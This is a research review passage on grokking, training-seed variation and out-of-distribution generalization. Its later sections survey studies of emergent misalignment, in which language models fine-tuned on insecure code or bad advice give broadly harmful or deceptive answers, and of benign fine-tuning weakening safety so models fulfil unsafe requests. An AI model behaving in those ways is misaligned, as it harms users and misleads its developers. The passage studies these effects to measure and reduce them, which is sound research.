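In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 epochs, then rose to nearly 100%.

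From the trained weights, the researchers worked out how the network adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. For inputs a and b, it then scores each possible answer c using terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113. Each term is largest when c is the correct remainder. A single value of w would score some wrong answers almost as highly, but the network adds the terms for five values, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

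Knowing the final method, the researchers could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output to see how much its training performance relied on them, and separately kept only those frequencies to see how well they worked alone. Training had three phases:

- Until epoch 1,400, the network memorized the examples without using these frequencies.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it came to rely on them more and more, while the test loss stayed flat.
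- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the memorized solution faded and test performance suddenly improved.

The general solution formed gradually, well before the test score improved. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which favors whichever solution fits the data with smaller weights. With less weight decay the change took much longer, and without any regularization it never happened. With enough training data there was no delay.

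Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that even linear regression, when trained with weight decay, can fit its training data early, generalize poorly for a long time and eventually reach an arbitrarily small error. They also show that changing the training settings can lengthen or remove this delay.

The two-feature model illustrates late generalization. Suppose both features equal the target in training, as before, and the intended rule gives them equal weight. Let the step size be 0.1, the weight decay 0.001 and every target 1 or −1. Fitting the training data corrects the sum of the weights, a + b, so its error shrinks by about 20% per step. Only weight decay affects the difference, a − b, which shrinks by 0.01% per step. A 99% reduction takes about 21 steps for the error in the sum and about 46,000 for the difference. Halving the weight decay would roughly double the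 number of steps for the difference.

Weight decay pushes the two weights toward equality regardless of which rule the developer intended. If the intended rule used only the first feature, no amount of extra training would produce it. Longer training therefore helps only when something in the training process favors the intended rule.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a setting in which grokking occurs without weight decay, and warns that similar learning curves can have different causes.

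### When both rules fit the data

In the addition experiment, the test pairs came from the same distribution as the training pairs, so an ordinary held-out test would reveal the delay. A delay in out-of-distribution generalization is easier to miss because the held-out score may already be perfect.

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports such a delay in small transformers trained from scratch. In one task, taken from McCoy, Frank and Linzen, the network turned statements into questions. In another, it changed verbs from past to present tense. The training examples for the tense task fit both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. The rules give different answers for "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", where agreement with "zebra" gives the correct verb, "smiles",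 and agreement with "peacocks" gives "smile".

Murty and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of five depths for 300,000 steps. If they had stopped when in-distribution accuracy levelled off, average OOD accuracy at the best depth would have been below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. By the end of training, it was nearly 90% for questions and nearly 80% for tense. Earlier researchers had reported less than 20% on these tasks and concluded that ordinary transformers can't learn the grammatical rule. Murty and colleagues attribute those low scores to early stopping and to networks that were too shallow or too deep.

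Even with the longer training, some seeds never passed 80% OOD accuracy. Most did at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks.

A network can switch rules even when both already fit its examples. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the reason to other sentences in the training data. Besides turning statements into questions, the networks learned to copy some statements unchanged. These could include sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Word order alone is a poor guide to which verb belongs to which noun in such sentences, so training on them encourages a network to represent grammatical structure.

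Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each version of the data, and every run scored 100% in distribution. No seed learned the correct rule for questions when all the copied statements were simple, but the seeds strongly favored that rule when all the statements were more complex. When the data mixed the two kinds, more of the runs were unstable, with out-of-distribution accuracy that kept rising and falling while in-distribution accuracy stayed steady.

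To measure this instability, they calculated the average change in OOD accuracy between neighbouring checkpoints:

total variation = (1/T) Σₜ |accuracyₜ − accuracyₜ₋₁|

Here T is the number of checkpoints, saved every 2,000 steps. Over 300,000 steps, a run that switches once from 0% to 100% has a total variation of about 0.7 points, while a run that moves by 30 points between consecutive checkpoints has a total variation of 30 points.

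The runs with low total variation all ended near 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture, so each had settled on one rule. The final score of an unstable run depended partly on when training stopped. Qin and colleagues argue that competition between the two kinds of sentence also causes the delay, because a network trained on only one kind learns the corresponding rule without a late transition.

The results also depended on how many different structures the copied sentences had. With fewer than 5, networks were stable but had only memorized how to handle those structures. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably learned the correct rule. So as variety increases, seeds can become less consistent before they become more consistent.

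### A kind of generalization that never arrived

In other cases, even very long training doesn't help. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,000 entities. Each basic fact linked two entities, like "Barack's wife is Michelle." The training data also included combined facts, such as where Barack's wife was born, which follow from two basic facts. The researchers left 5% of the basic facts out of these combinations, so they appeared in training only on their own.

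The network fit its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, its accuracy on unseen combinations of the 95% of basic facts that were not reserved was at most 9.2%, but it approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. On combinations of the reserved 5%, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

The in-distribution delay has much the same explanation as the delay in the addition task. Apart from the reserved facts, the training set had about 38,000 basic facts and 7.2 times as many combined ones, so memorizing everything meant storing roughly 312,000 facts. The general solution looks up one basic fact in the lower layers and the next in the upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of each basic fact, or 76,000 in all. Regularization slowly pushes the network toward this more compact solution. When the researchers raised the ratio of combined to basic facts to 18,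 which makes memorizing even less efficient, the network reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

The same mechanism explains the OOD failure. Training stores a fact in the upper layers only if that fact appears as the second step of some combination. The reserved facts never did, so the upper layers didn't contain them. This mechanism is much stronger evidence than a long flat curve alone that the network would never gain the ability. The network did eventually generalize out of distribution on a second task, comparing entities' attributes, so the limitation was specific to combining facts.

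### Seeds that decide whether and when

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studied how often delayed generalization happens. Ootani took a language model with only 11,856 parameters and a little pretraining on web text, and fine-tuned it to add two digits modulo 10. In the main comparison, the model trained on 80% of the 100 possible pairs, and a run counted as a success if its accuracy on held-out pairs ever reached 70%.

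| Weight decay | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0% |

With weight decay of 0.1, the change came between about epoch 320 and epoch 760, depending on the seed. Runs lasted no more than 1,500 epochs, so some that failed at lower weight decay may have needed more time. At 1.0, the penalty was probably too strong for the model to learn the task at all, since its best held-out accuracy averaged only 2%.

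Ootani also repeated 300 runs with the same seeds but a different number of processor threads, which affects only rounding errors. This changed the outcome for 49 seeds. One seed's result fell from 80% to 0%, while another's rose from 25% to 100%. But the number of successful runs only went from 74 with one thread to 81 with four. Rounding errors therefore affected which runs succeeded much more than how many did, as might be expected from Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment. Like Nanda and colleagues, Ootani tested on held-out pairs from the training distribution, so the experiment doesn't show how often the seed affects which rule a model learns when more than one fits the training data.

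Similar delays may occur during pretraining. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints using pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and found delayed generalization for five grammatical phenomena. The model's internal representation of what is grammatical also became more predictive afterwards. Two checkpoints from one pretraining run could therefore be rather different starting points for fine-tuning.

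### Longer fine-tuning and rare examples

Fine-tuned models can also keep improving on diagnostic sets after their in-distribution accuracy levels off, though often for a different reason. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for 20 epochs. Its MNLI accuracy levelled off around epoch 3, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about epoch 10.

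They attribute the late improvement to the few training examples that contradict the word-overlap heuristic. They counted 727 of these, more than the 261 that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had found but still under 0.2% of the training set, so a model could get them all wrong with little effect on its training accuracy. On a broader group of examples with high word overlap, the training loss took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. BERT was therefore still fitting the examples that distinguish the two rules after it appeared to have finished learning.

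Tu and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting the non-entailment examples with the most word overlap. After they deleted 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of random examples did not have this effect.

Bandel and colleagues compared models after one epoch and after six on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. The last column averages the results on the two kinds of HANS case, which are equally common.

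| Model | MNLI, epoch 1 to 6 | Cases that fit the heuristic | Contrary cases | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 83.8% to 84.5% | 97.3% to 62.0% | 3.6% to 43.5% | 50.5% to 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 84.9% to 85.8% | 91.1% to 82.6% | 27.6% to 68.0% | 59.4% to 75.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9% to 87.1% | 99.4% to 98.0% | 9.7% to 76.8% | 54.6% to 87.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8% to 89.3% | 99.8% to 99.6% | 81.4% to 92.4% | 90.6% to 96.0% |

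BERT-base improved by 40 points on the contrary cases but lost 35 on the others, so its average barely moved. It seems mostly to have become less likely to answer "entailment" when sentences share words, rather than better at identifying the right answer. RoBERTa-base is a much clearer case of late generalization, because it gained 67 points on the contrary cases and lost only about one on the others.

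The comparison also shows that much of the early gap between RoBERTa-large and RoBERTa-base comes from how fast they learn rules rather than which rules they eventually learn. After one epoch, RoBERTa-large is 72 points ahead on the contrary cases, but after six epochs its lead is only 16.

More training doesn't always help, especially when it includes more data that support the heuristic. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the MNLI examples that are hardest to learn. About a quarter of the dataset was enough for good scores on both MNLI and HANS, but when they added another 13%, the model no longer scored well on HANS.

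### An advantage that shrinks during fine-tuning

Pretrained image models show a different pattern. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured how much better a model does out of distribution than its ordinary accuracy would predict. They call this effective robustness:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy

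The predicted OOD accuracy comes from a curve fitted to many other models. The curve predicts that a model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet will get about 47% on ImageNetV2, an OOD test set collected later in a similar way, and that a model with 80% will get about 69%.

Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained models' effective robustness, the out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy they have beyond what their in-distribution accuracy predicts, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then shrank, while their OOD accuracy kept rising. By the end, it had disappeared on ImageNetV2 but not entirely on two other test sets. Models trained from scratch never had significant effective robustness. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model scores 60% in distribution and 52% OOD halfway through fine-tuning, then 80% and 69% at the end. If the predicted OOD accuracies are 47% and 69%, its effective robustness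 falls from 5 points to zero even though its OOD accuracy rises by 17 points.

At its peak, the best pretrained model correctly classified 10% of the images that every model in the comparison group got wrong. By the end of fine-tuning, its pattern of right and wrong answers was more like theirs. This suggests that long fine-tuning can remove some of what pretraining contributed. Mixing pretraining images into fine-tuning preserved more of the model's accuracy on those images, but not its advantage on the images the other models got wrong. Stopping early wouldn't necessarily be better, because it would also lower OOD accuracy.

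### Reinforcement learning with one example

More recent language models can keep improving after training accuracy levels off, even when they train on a single problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by having it repeatedly attempt one mathematics problem and rewarding correct final answers. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 other problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as when they trained it on about 1,200 problems.

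For two closely studied training problems, training accuracy levelled off before step 100. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests kept rising, by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with one problem and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the other. The model's working on the training problem eventually degenerated into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct steps, but its answers to the test problems stayed readable and accurate.

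This resembles grokking but probably has a different cause. Adding weight decay to the basic training method made almost no difference (71.4% against 71.8% without it). A loss term that encourages varied answers did help, since the model improved little after step 150 without it. The model could also solve most steps of one of the training problems before training, and part of the improvement came from putting answers in the required format. Training may therefore have made existing abilities more reliable instead of replacing a memorized solution with a general one.

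### Telling late runs from runs that never switch

Delays like these can make a seed effect appear and then vanish. Suppose every run eventually switches from 0% to 100% on a diagnostic set, at times spread evenly between steps 2,000 and 10,000. At step 6,000 half the runs have switched, so the standard deviation across runs is 50 points. By step 10,000 all the runs have switched, and the standard deviation is zero.

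Now suppose that only half the runs ever switch, at times spread evenly between steps 2,000 and 6,000:

| Step | Every run switches: share so far | Standard deviation | Half never switch: share so far | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0 points | 0% | 0 points |
| 4,000 | 25% | 43 points | 25% | 43 points |
| 6,000 | 50% | 50 points | 50% | 50 points |
| 8,000 | 75% | 43 points | 50% | 50 points |
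| 10,000 | 100% | 0 points | 50% | 50 points |

Until step 6,000, the scores look the same whether every run eventually switches or some never do, so training more seeds for that long would not help to tell the two cases apart. Continuing the runs that haven't switched is more useful. If every run eventually switches, each of these has an even chance of switching by step 8,000, and the chance that none of ten does is less than one in a thousand.

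In practice, nobody knows how late a run can switch, so one that stays flat could still switch later. The whole accuracy curve is more informative than the final score because it can show whether a run has settled or is still moving between rules. The loss on rare counterexamples in the training data can show whether the model still has something to learn from them. Internal measurements like those of Nanda and colleagues can reveal a general solution before test accuracy rises, but they require knowing what that solution looks like.

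A measure of the model's uncertainty might be easier to apply. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) studied transformers that learn modular arithmetic from examples in their input. It found that uncertainty about the right model collapses when the transformers start to generalize, and that this can be detected without labelled test examples. The evidence comes only from an artificial setting, and a model might also become certain of the wrong rule.

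Stopping time probably explains some of the variation among the hundred BERT models, but not all of it, as Zhou and colleagues' checkpoints suggested. McCoy and colleagues stopped training after three epochs, and Bandel and colleagues' results suggest that scores on the contrary lexical-overlap cases were still changing quickly at that point. But longer training didn't bring Juneja and colleagues' clusters of question-pair models together, and Tu and colleagues' five BERT-base runs had a standard deviation of 3.4 points on HANS, even though each could train for up to 20 epochs. Tu and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by its MNLI score, so differences in stopping time could account for part of that spread too. Training the lowest-scoring of the hundred models for another ten epochs would test the effect of stopping time more directly.

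## Seed variation in goals, safety and misaligned behaviour

Most of the models discussed so far classified sentences, did arithmetic or answered factual questions. For safety, it matters more whether the seed can change what an agent pursues, or how often an assistant gives harmful advice. The clearest evidence about goals comes from small agents with no pretraining.

### Agents trained to reach a yellow line

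Researchers trained more than 1,000 small agents in a simplified maze. In the first experiments, the goal was always a yellow line, so an agent had no reason during training to rely on color more than shape, or the reverse. The researchers then offered each agent two objects, one with only the right shape and one with only the right color. They recorded which object the agent reached first, and counted its steps to check that agents making the unintended choice were still competent.

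Most of the first 100 agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, which looks like a preference for color, but many of the same agents chose the line when it was green. The agents differed only in the seed, which set their starting weights and the order of the training levels, yet two fully competent agents could make opposite choices.

The likely cause is the way the agents received images. Each image had separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green. An agent could therefore find the yellow line using only the red channel or only the green one. On a black background, the channel an agent relies on determines which test objects it can detect:

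| Objects offered | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red line, yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line, yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Blue line, yellow gem | Gem only | Gem only |

The results mostly fit this account. All the agents chose the gem over a blue line. Agents that preferred the green line to the gem often also preferred a green line to a red one, as agents relying on the green channel should. The original background textures were spread unevenly across the channels, and when the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the difference between red and green lines disappeared. So an agent that seems to prefer yellow may just be unable to see the line. The channels don't explain everything, though, since some agents preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem.

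The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested them in 11 settings. About ten agents behaved unlike the rest, including the only one that preferred a white gem to a yellow line without losing any skill. If such an agent appears on average once in 512 runs, there is an 82% chance that 100 runs would produce none, and it would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

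### Emergent misalignment

Pretrained language models start with much more structure, so the seed might have less effect on what they learn. The best-studied test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples causes harmful behavior on unrelated topics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

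Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the more recent GPT-4.1.

The training examples fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to act maliciously. The same code did not cause broad misalignment when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent that the examples imply.

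*Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* distinguishes broad misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behavior is diffuse and doesn't serve any particular goal. In the journal's peer-review file, one referee was not fully convinced and argued that the model simply infers a hidden objective and applies it elsewhere. For seed variation, the label matters less than the fact that several generalizations fit the training data.

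Betley and colleagues trained many of their models more than once, but they mostly report averages. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, they plot the range over five seeds but don't give each seed's result. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports only the mean for its three-seed experiments. A mean doesn't show how much results vary between seeds, because a mean of 20% could come from three runs at 20%, or from one run at 60% and two at zero.

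### Two seeds for each of twelve models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) give separate results for each seed in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each, though one model has a result for only one seed. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect of insecure code is the average score after training on secure code minus the average score after training on insecure code, so a positive number means insecure code made the model less aligned.

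| Model | Parameters | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Significantly less aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | With both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | With both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | With the second only |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | With the second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | With the second only |
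| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 | With neither |

The other six models showed no significant effect. Using only the first seed would have revealed emergent misalignment in 2 of 12 models, and using only the second would have revealed it in 5 of 11.

The mixed results for the three models don't establish that the seed changed their behavior. An effect can be significant with one seed and not with the other even when the two estimates don't differ significantly from each other. The published p-values allow a rough estimate of the error in each effect. If the two seeds had similar errors, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 0.14 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.07 for Qwen3-30B-Base.

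Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein count as unaffected, gives stronger evidence of a seed effect. Fine-tuning on insecure code made it slightly less aligned with one seed and slightly more aligned with the other, and the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.005. But across 11 models, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 5% of the time.

The seed may also affect when misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly less aligned than the secure-code one. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. At those checkpoints, the first run had learned 97% of the coding task and the second 75%. A stopping point chosen from the first run would therefore have been too late for the second.

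The difference was larger on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base finished learning the task before it became less truthful. With the other, its last safe checkpoint was at step 3, when it had learned 6% of the task. Llama-3.1-70B also learned most of the task first with one seed, but with the other it became less truthful before it made any measurable progress on the task. These results come from one pair of runs per model, and a checkpoint can look safe only because the test missed a small effect. Still, they suggest that stopping training early could work for one run and fail for another run of the same recipe.

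Schreiber and Goldstein recommend early stopping because misalignment usually appeared after models had learned most of the task. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about early stopping, since their Qwen models kept improving at the task after misalignment had begun to rise. The late onset resembles grokking, but the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports two differences. Removing weight decay did not affect how misalignment developed, and training for several epochs made misalignment level off.

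### Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this depends on the seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using five seeds for each combination. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

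After fine-tuning, the models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied. The spread across the five seeds was widest for Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, which fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. The models' answers were partly random, so testing a single model five times would also have produced some spread. With 440 requests, this randomness adds a standard deviation of at most about 2 percentage points, and five runs would then usually span less than 5 points. The seed therefore probably contributed to the 9-point range, though this was the widest range among many settings.

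When Fraser and colleagues removed the randomness from the answers, the seeds still produced some variation, enough to affect comparisons between training methods. For the Llama models, more random word choice led to more harmful answers on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one fine-tuned model could have concluded the opposite. Earlier studies disagreed about whether training for more epochs makes models more or less harmful. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run such experiments only once, so seed noise could partly explain the disagreement.

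The content of the data mattered more than the seed. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own, fine-tuning did much less damage.

Itzhak and colleagues compared seeds in their study of cognitive biases, which found that the pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a standard knowledge test. The direction of a bias was more consistent. The original OLMo and T5 models leaned in opposite directions on two biases, and most of the new fine-tunes kept the direction of their pretrained model, even when trained on the other model's instruction data.

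Itzhak and colleagues conclude that randomness in fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model expresses a bias it already has. This is plausible, but they partly assume it in their causal framework, where randomness can affect the observed bias but not the underlying one. Their bias scores, averaged over three seeds, also correlated only moderately with those of the original fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). Some of the mismatch probably comes from their use of adapters and, for T5, a smaller dataset.

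### Equal rates with different behavior

A single misalignment rate can make two models look more alike than they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduce EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models, and tested these on questions outside the training topic.

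Some behaviors are common even before fine-tuning, so EMERGE measures each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deception rises from 50% to 70%, for example, the change is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

Domingues and colleagues also gave every model the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. Of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical misalignment rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. The median largest difference within a pair was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they measured the same fine-tune on different samples of questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the original questions but changed discrimination by 0.18.

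The overall rate is still a fairly good measure of how much a model changed. Its rank correlation with the average change across the eight behaviors was 0.84. It is much less informative about deception, which was often the behavior that differed most between models with equal rates.

These comparisons are between different models and datasets, with one seed per fine-tune. They don't show that two seeds of the same recipe would differ this much, and they would probably differ less. But the comparisons show that equal overall rates are weak evidence that two runs learned the same behavior. HANS has a similar problem, because its overall score hides large differences between constructions.

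### Agreement on an unintended rule

Different runs might agree because pretraining makes one generalization much easier to learn than the others. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* provides evidence for this, reporting that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal direction for general misalignment. The researchers got models to give bad advice on the training topic alone by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The general solution reached a lower loss than this narrow one and held up better when the model was perturbed. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had made it easier to learn.

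*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found similar rates of misalignment on prompts from other topics after medical (26.8%), financial (34.5%) and sports (27.3%) training. The three models also shifted by almost the same amount toward a fixed set of misaligned answers, although the medical model had written those answers. The EMERGE results are also a reason not to infer too much from similar overall rates.

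If the broad solution were only one of several equally good ones, a different training setup might produce a better-aligned model that fits the data just as well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a model in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using 29 different schedules for how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They then searched for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss was also better aligned, and recorded the largest gap in alignment.

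The largest gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but it fell to between 1.5 and 4 points with 200 or more questions. Runs that fit the bad advice better were generally less aligned, and none of the schedules led to a clearly better solution.

The large gaps on small sets of questions may still reflect real differences between runs. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 or 100 answers to each question, so randomness in the answers is unlikely to explain gaps of that size. The runs may have differed on particular questions in ways that cancelled out over a larger set, much as the BERT models disagreed on individual examples but had similar overall scores. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and it varied the schedule instead of the seed, so it can't rule out that an occasional seed produces different behaviour.

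Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict how misaligned its answers will be afterward. They used the activations on each test question to predict the alignment of the model's later answers to that question, and the predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. This fits Yang and Park's evidence that pretrained representations influence what fine-tuning teaches. But some questions may lead any model to give harmful answers, and the test predicts differences between questions, not between runs.

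Stability across training schedules doesn't imply stability across datasets. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The first round of bad advice made the model misaligned, and about 40 examples of good advice reversed most of the effect. The model then stayed aligned during the second round of bad advice, as if the good advice had made it resistant.

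However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, a second round of bad advice could make the model misaligned again, so the apparent resistance had depended on the difference in length. The experiment used one base model and did not compare seeds, so it doesn't show whether the result would also vary from run to run. It does show that a finding about misalignment can be an artifact of the dataset, which repeating the experiment on the same data with more seeds would not reveal.

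Agreement between seeds is therefore not enough by itself to indicate safety. In the two-feature example, a strong enough pretrained preference made nearly every run use the same feature, whether or not it was the intended one. The same could happen with emergent misalignment if pretraining makes the broad rule easy to learn and the narrow rule hard. Schreiber and Goldstein found significant misalignment in all 12 models after training on reckless medical advice, although insecure code had affected only some of them. With data like these, a new seed is unlikely to prevent misalignment. The developer would have to change the data or the training method, for example by adding the penalty that made the narrow solution learnable.

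### What follows for frontier systems

The evidence on the largest models comes from varying only the fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, with two seeds. Both runs became misaligned, but the effects were 3.06 and 4.42, the largest gap between seeds for any of their models. Runs of a very large model can therefore still differ in how misaligned they become. Two runs are too few to estimate the typical difference, and they have about an 81% chance of missing a behavior that appears in 10% of runs.

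It isn't clear that seed effects in smaller models extrapolate to larger ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment was stronger in larger models (correlation 0.67) and consistent only above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Their least affected model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, possibly because its unusual architecture limited what the adapter could modify. These findings are compatible if the effect becomes reliable only in very large models, but they could also differ because the studies used different data and model families.

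None of these studies repeated the pretraining of a large model. Developers rarely publish repeated full training runs, so there is no good estimate of how much two frontier models made by the same recipe would differ in their goals or safety. In the BERT experiments, the pretraining seed affected reliance on gender stereotypes, so it could plausibly affect an assistant's conduct too. The size of any such effect can't be estimated from those experiments, because an assistant is also trained at length on how to behave, which could reduce differences from pretraining or add new ones.

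The experiments with small agents show that different seeds can produce competent agents that pursue different objects, and that some of these agents are very rare. They don't show how often this would happen in a pretrained system. Finding a one-in-500 outcome in frontier models would take far more full training runs than any developer could afford. A more realistic experiment would repeat only the later stages of training from one pretrained model and report each run's behavior separately. This would measure the variation that those stages add, but every copy would inherit the same tendencies from pretraining.

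## Combining the predictions of several runs

A developer who has trained several copies of a model can combine them into an ensemble by averaging their predictions or taking a vote. This is different from averaging the copies' weights into a single model. An ensemble cancels some seed variation, but how much depends on what the copies have in common, and copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share a lot.

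### What averaging removes

Let σ_P² and σ_F² be the pretraining and fine-tuning parts of the variance of a single prediction. If M fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model make the prediction, the variance of their average is

Var(average) = σ_P² + σ_F²/M

When M fine-tuned copies share one pretraining run, averaging their predictions reduces the variance from fine-tuning noise, because that noise differs between copies. The pretraining seed affects all the copies in the same way, so the variance it contributes stays the same however many copies the developer adds. If each copy has its own pretraining run, both contributions shrink as M grows, and the variance of the average is (σ_P² + σ_F²)/M, where σ_P² is the variance from pretraining and σ_F² is the variance from fine-tuning.

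For individual answers in *The MultiBERTs*, pretraining accounted for about 35% of the variance. With that share, the variance that remains is:

| Copies in the ensemble | All from one pretrained model | Each from its own pretraining run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 48% | 20% |
| 20 | 38% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 35% | 0% |

Three separately pretrained copies (33%) would therefore do slightly better than any number of fine-tunes of one model. Image classifiers show a similar gap. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) compared ensembles of up to five networks and found that ensembles from a single pretrained checkpoint were clearly less accurate than ensembles from separate checkpoints.

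Neither column includes errors that every run makes. If the average prediction over all possible runs is wrong, a larger ensemble only gets closer to that wrong prediction.

### Voting on a rule

Suppose each run learns either the intended rule or a proxy, and an ensemble of 11 runs follows whichever rule the majority learned.

| Chance that one run learns the intended rule | Chance that a majority of 11 does | Chance that two single runs differ | Chance that two 11-run majorities differ |
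| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 7.8% | 42% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 92.2% | 42% | 14% |

Voting makes the outcome equally predictable in the first and last rows. But in the first row it does so by making the predictions follow the proxy more often, so a developer who measured only consistency would see an improvement while the model got worse.

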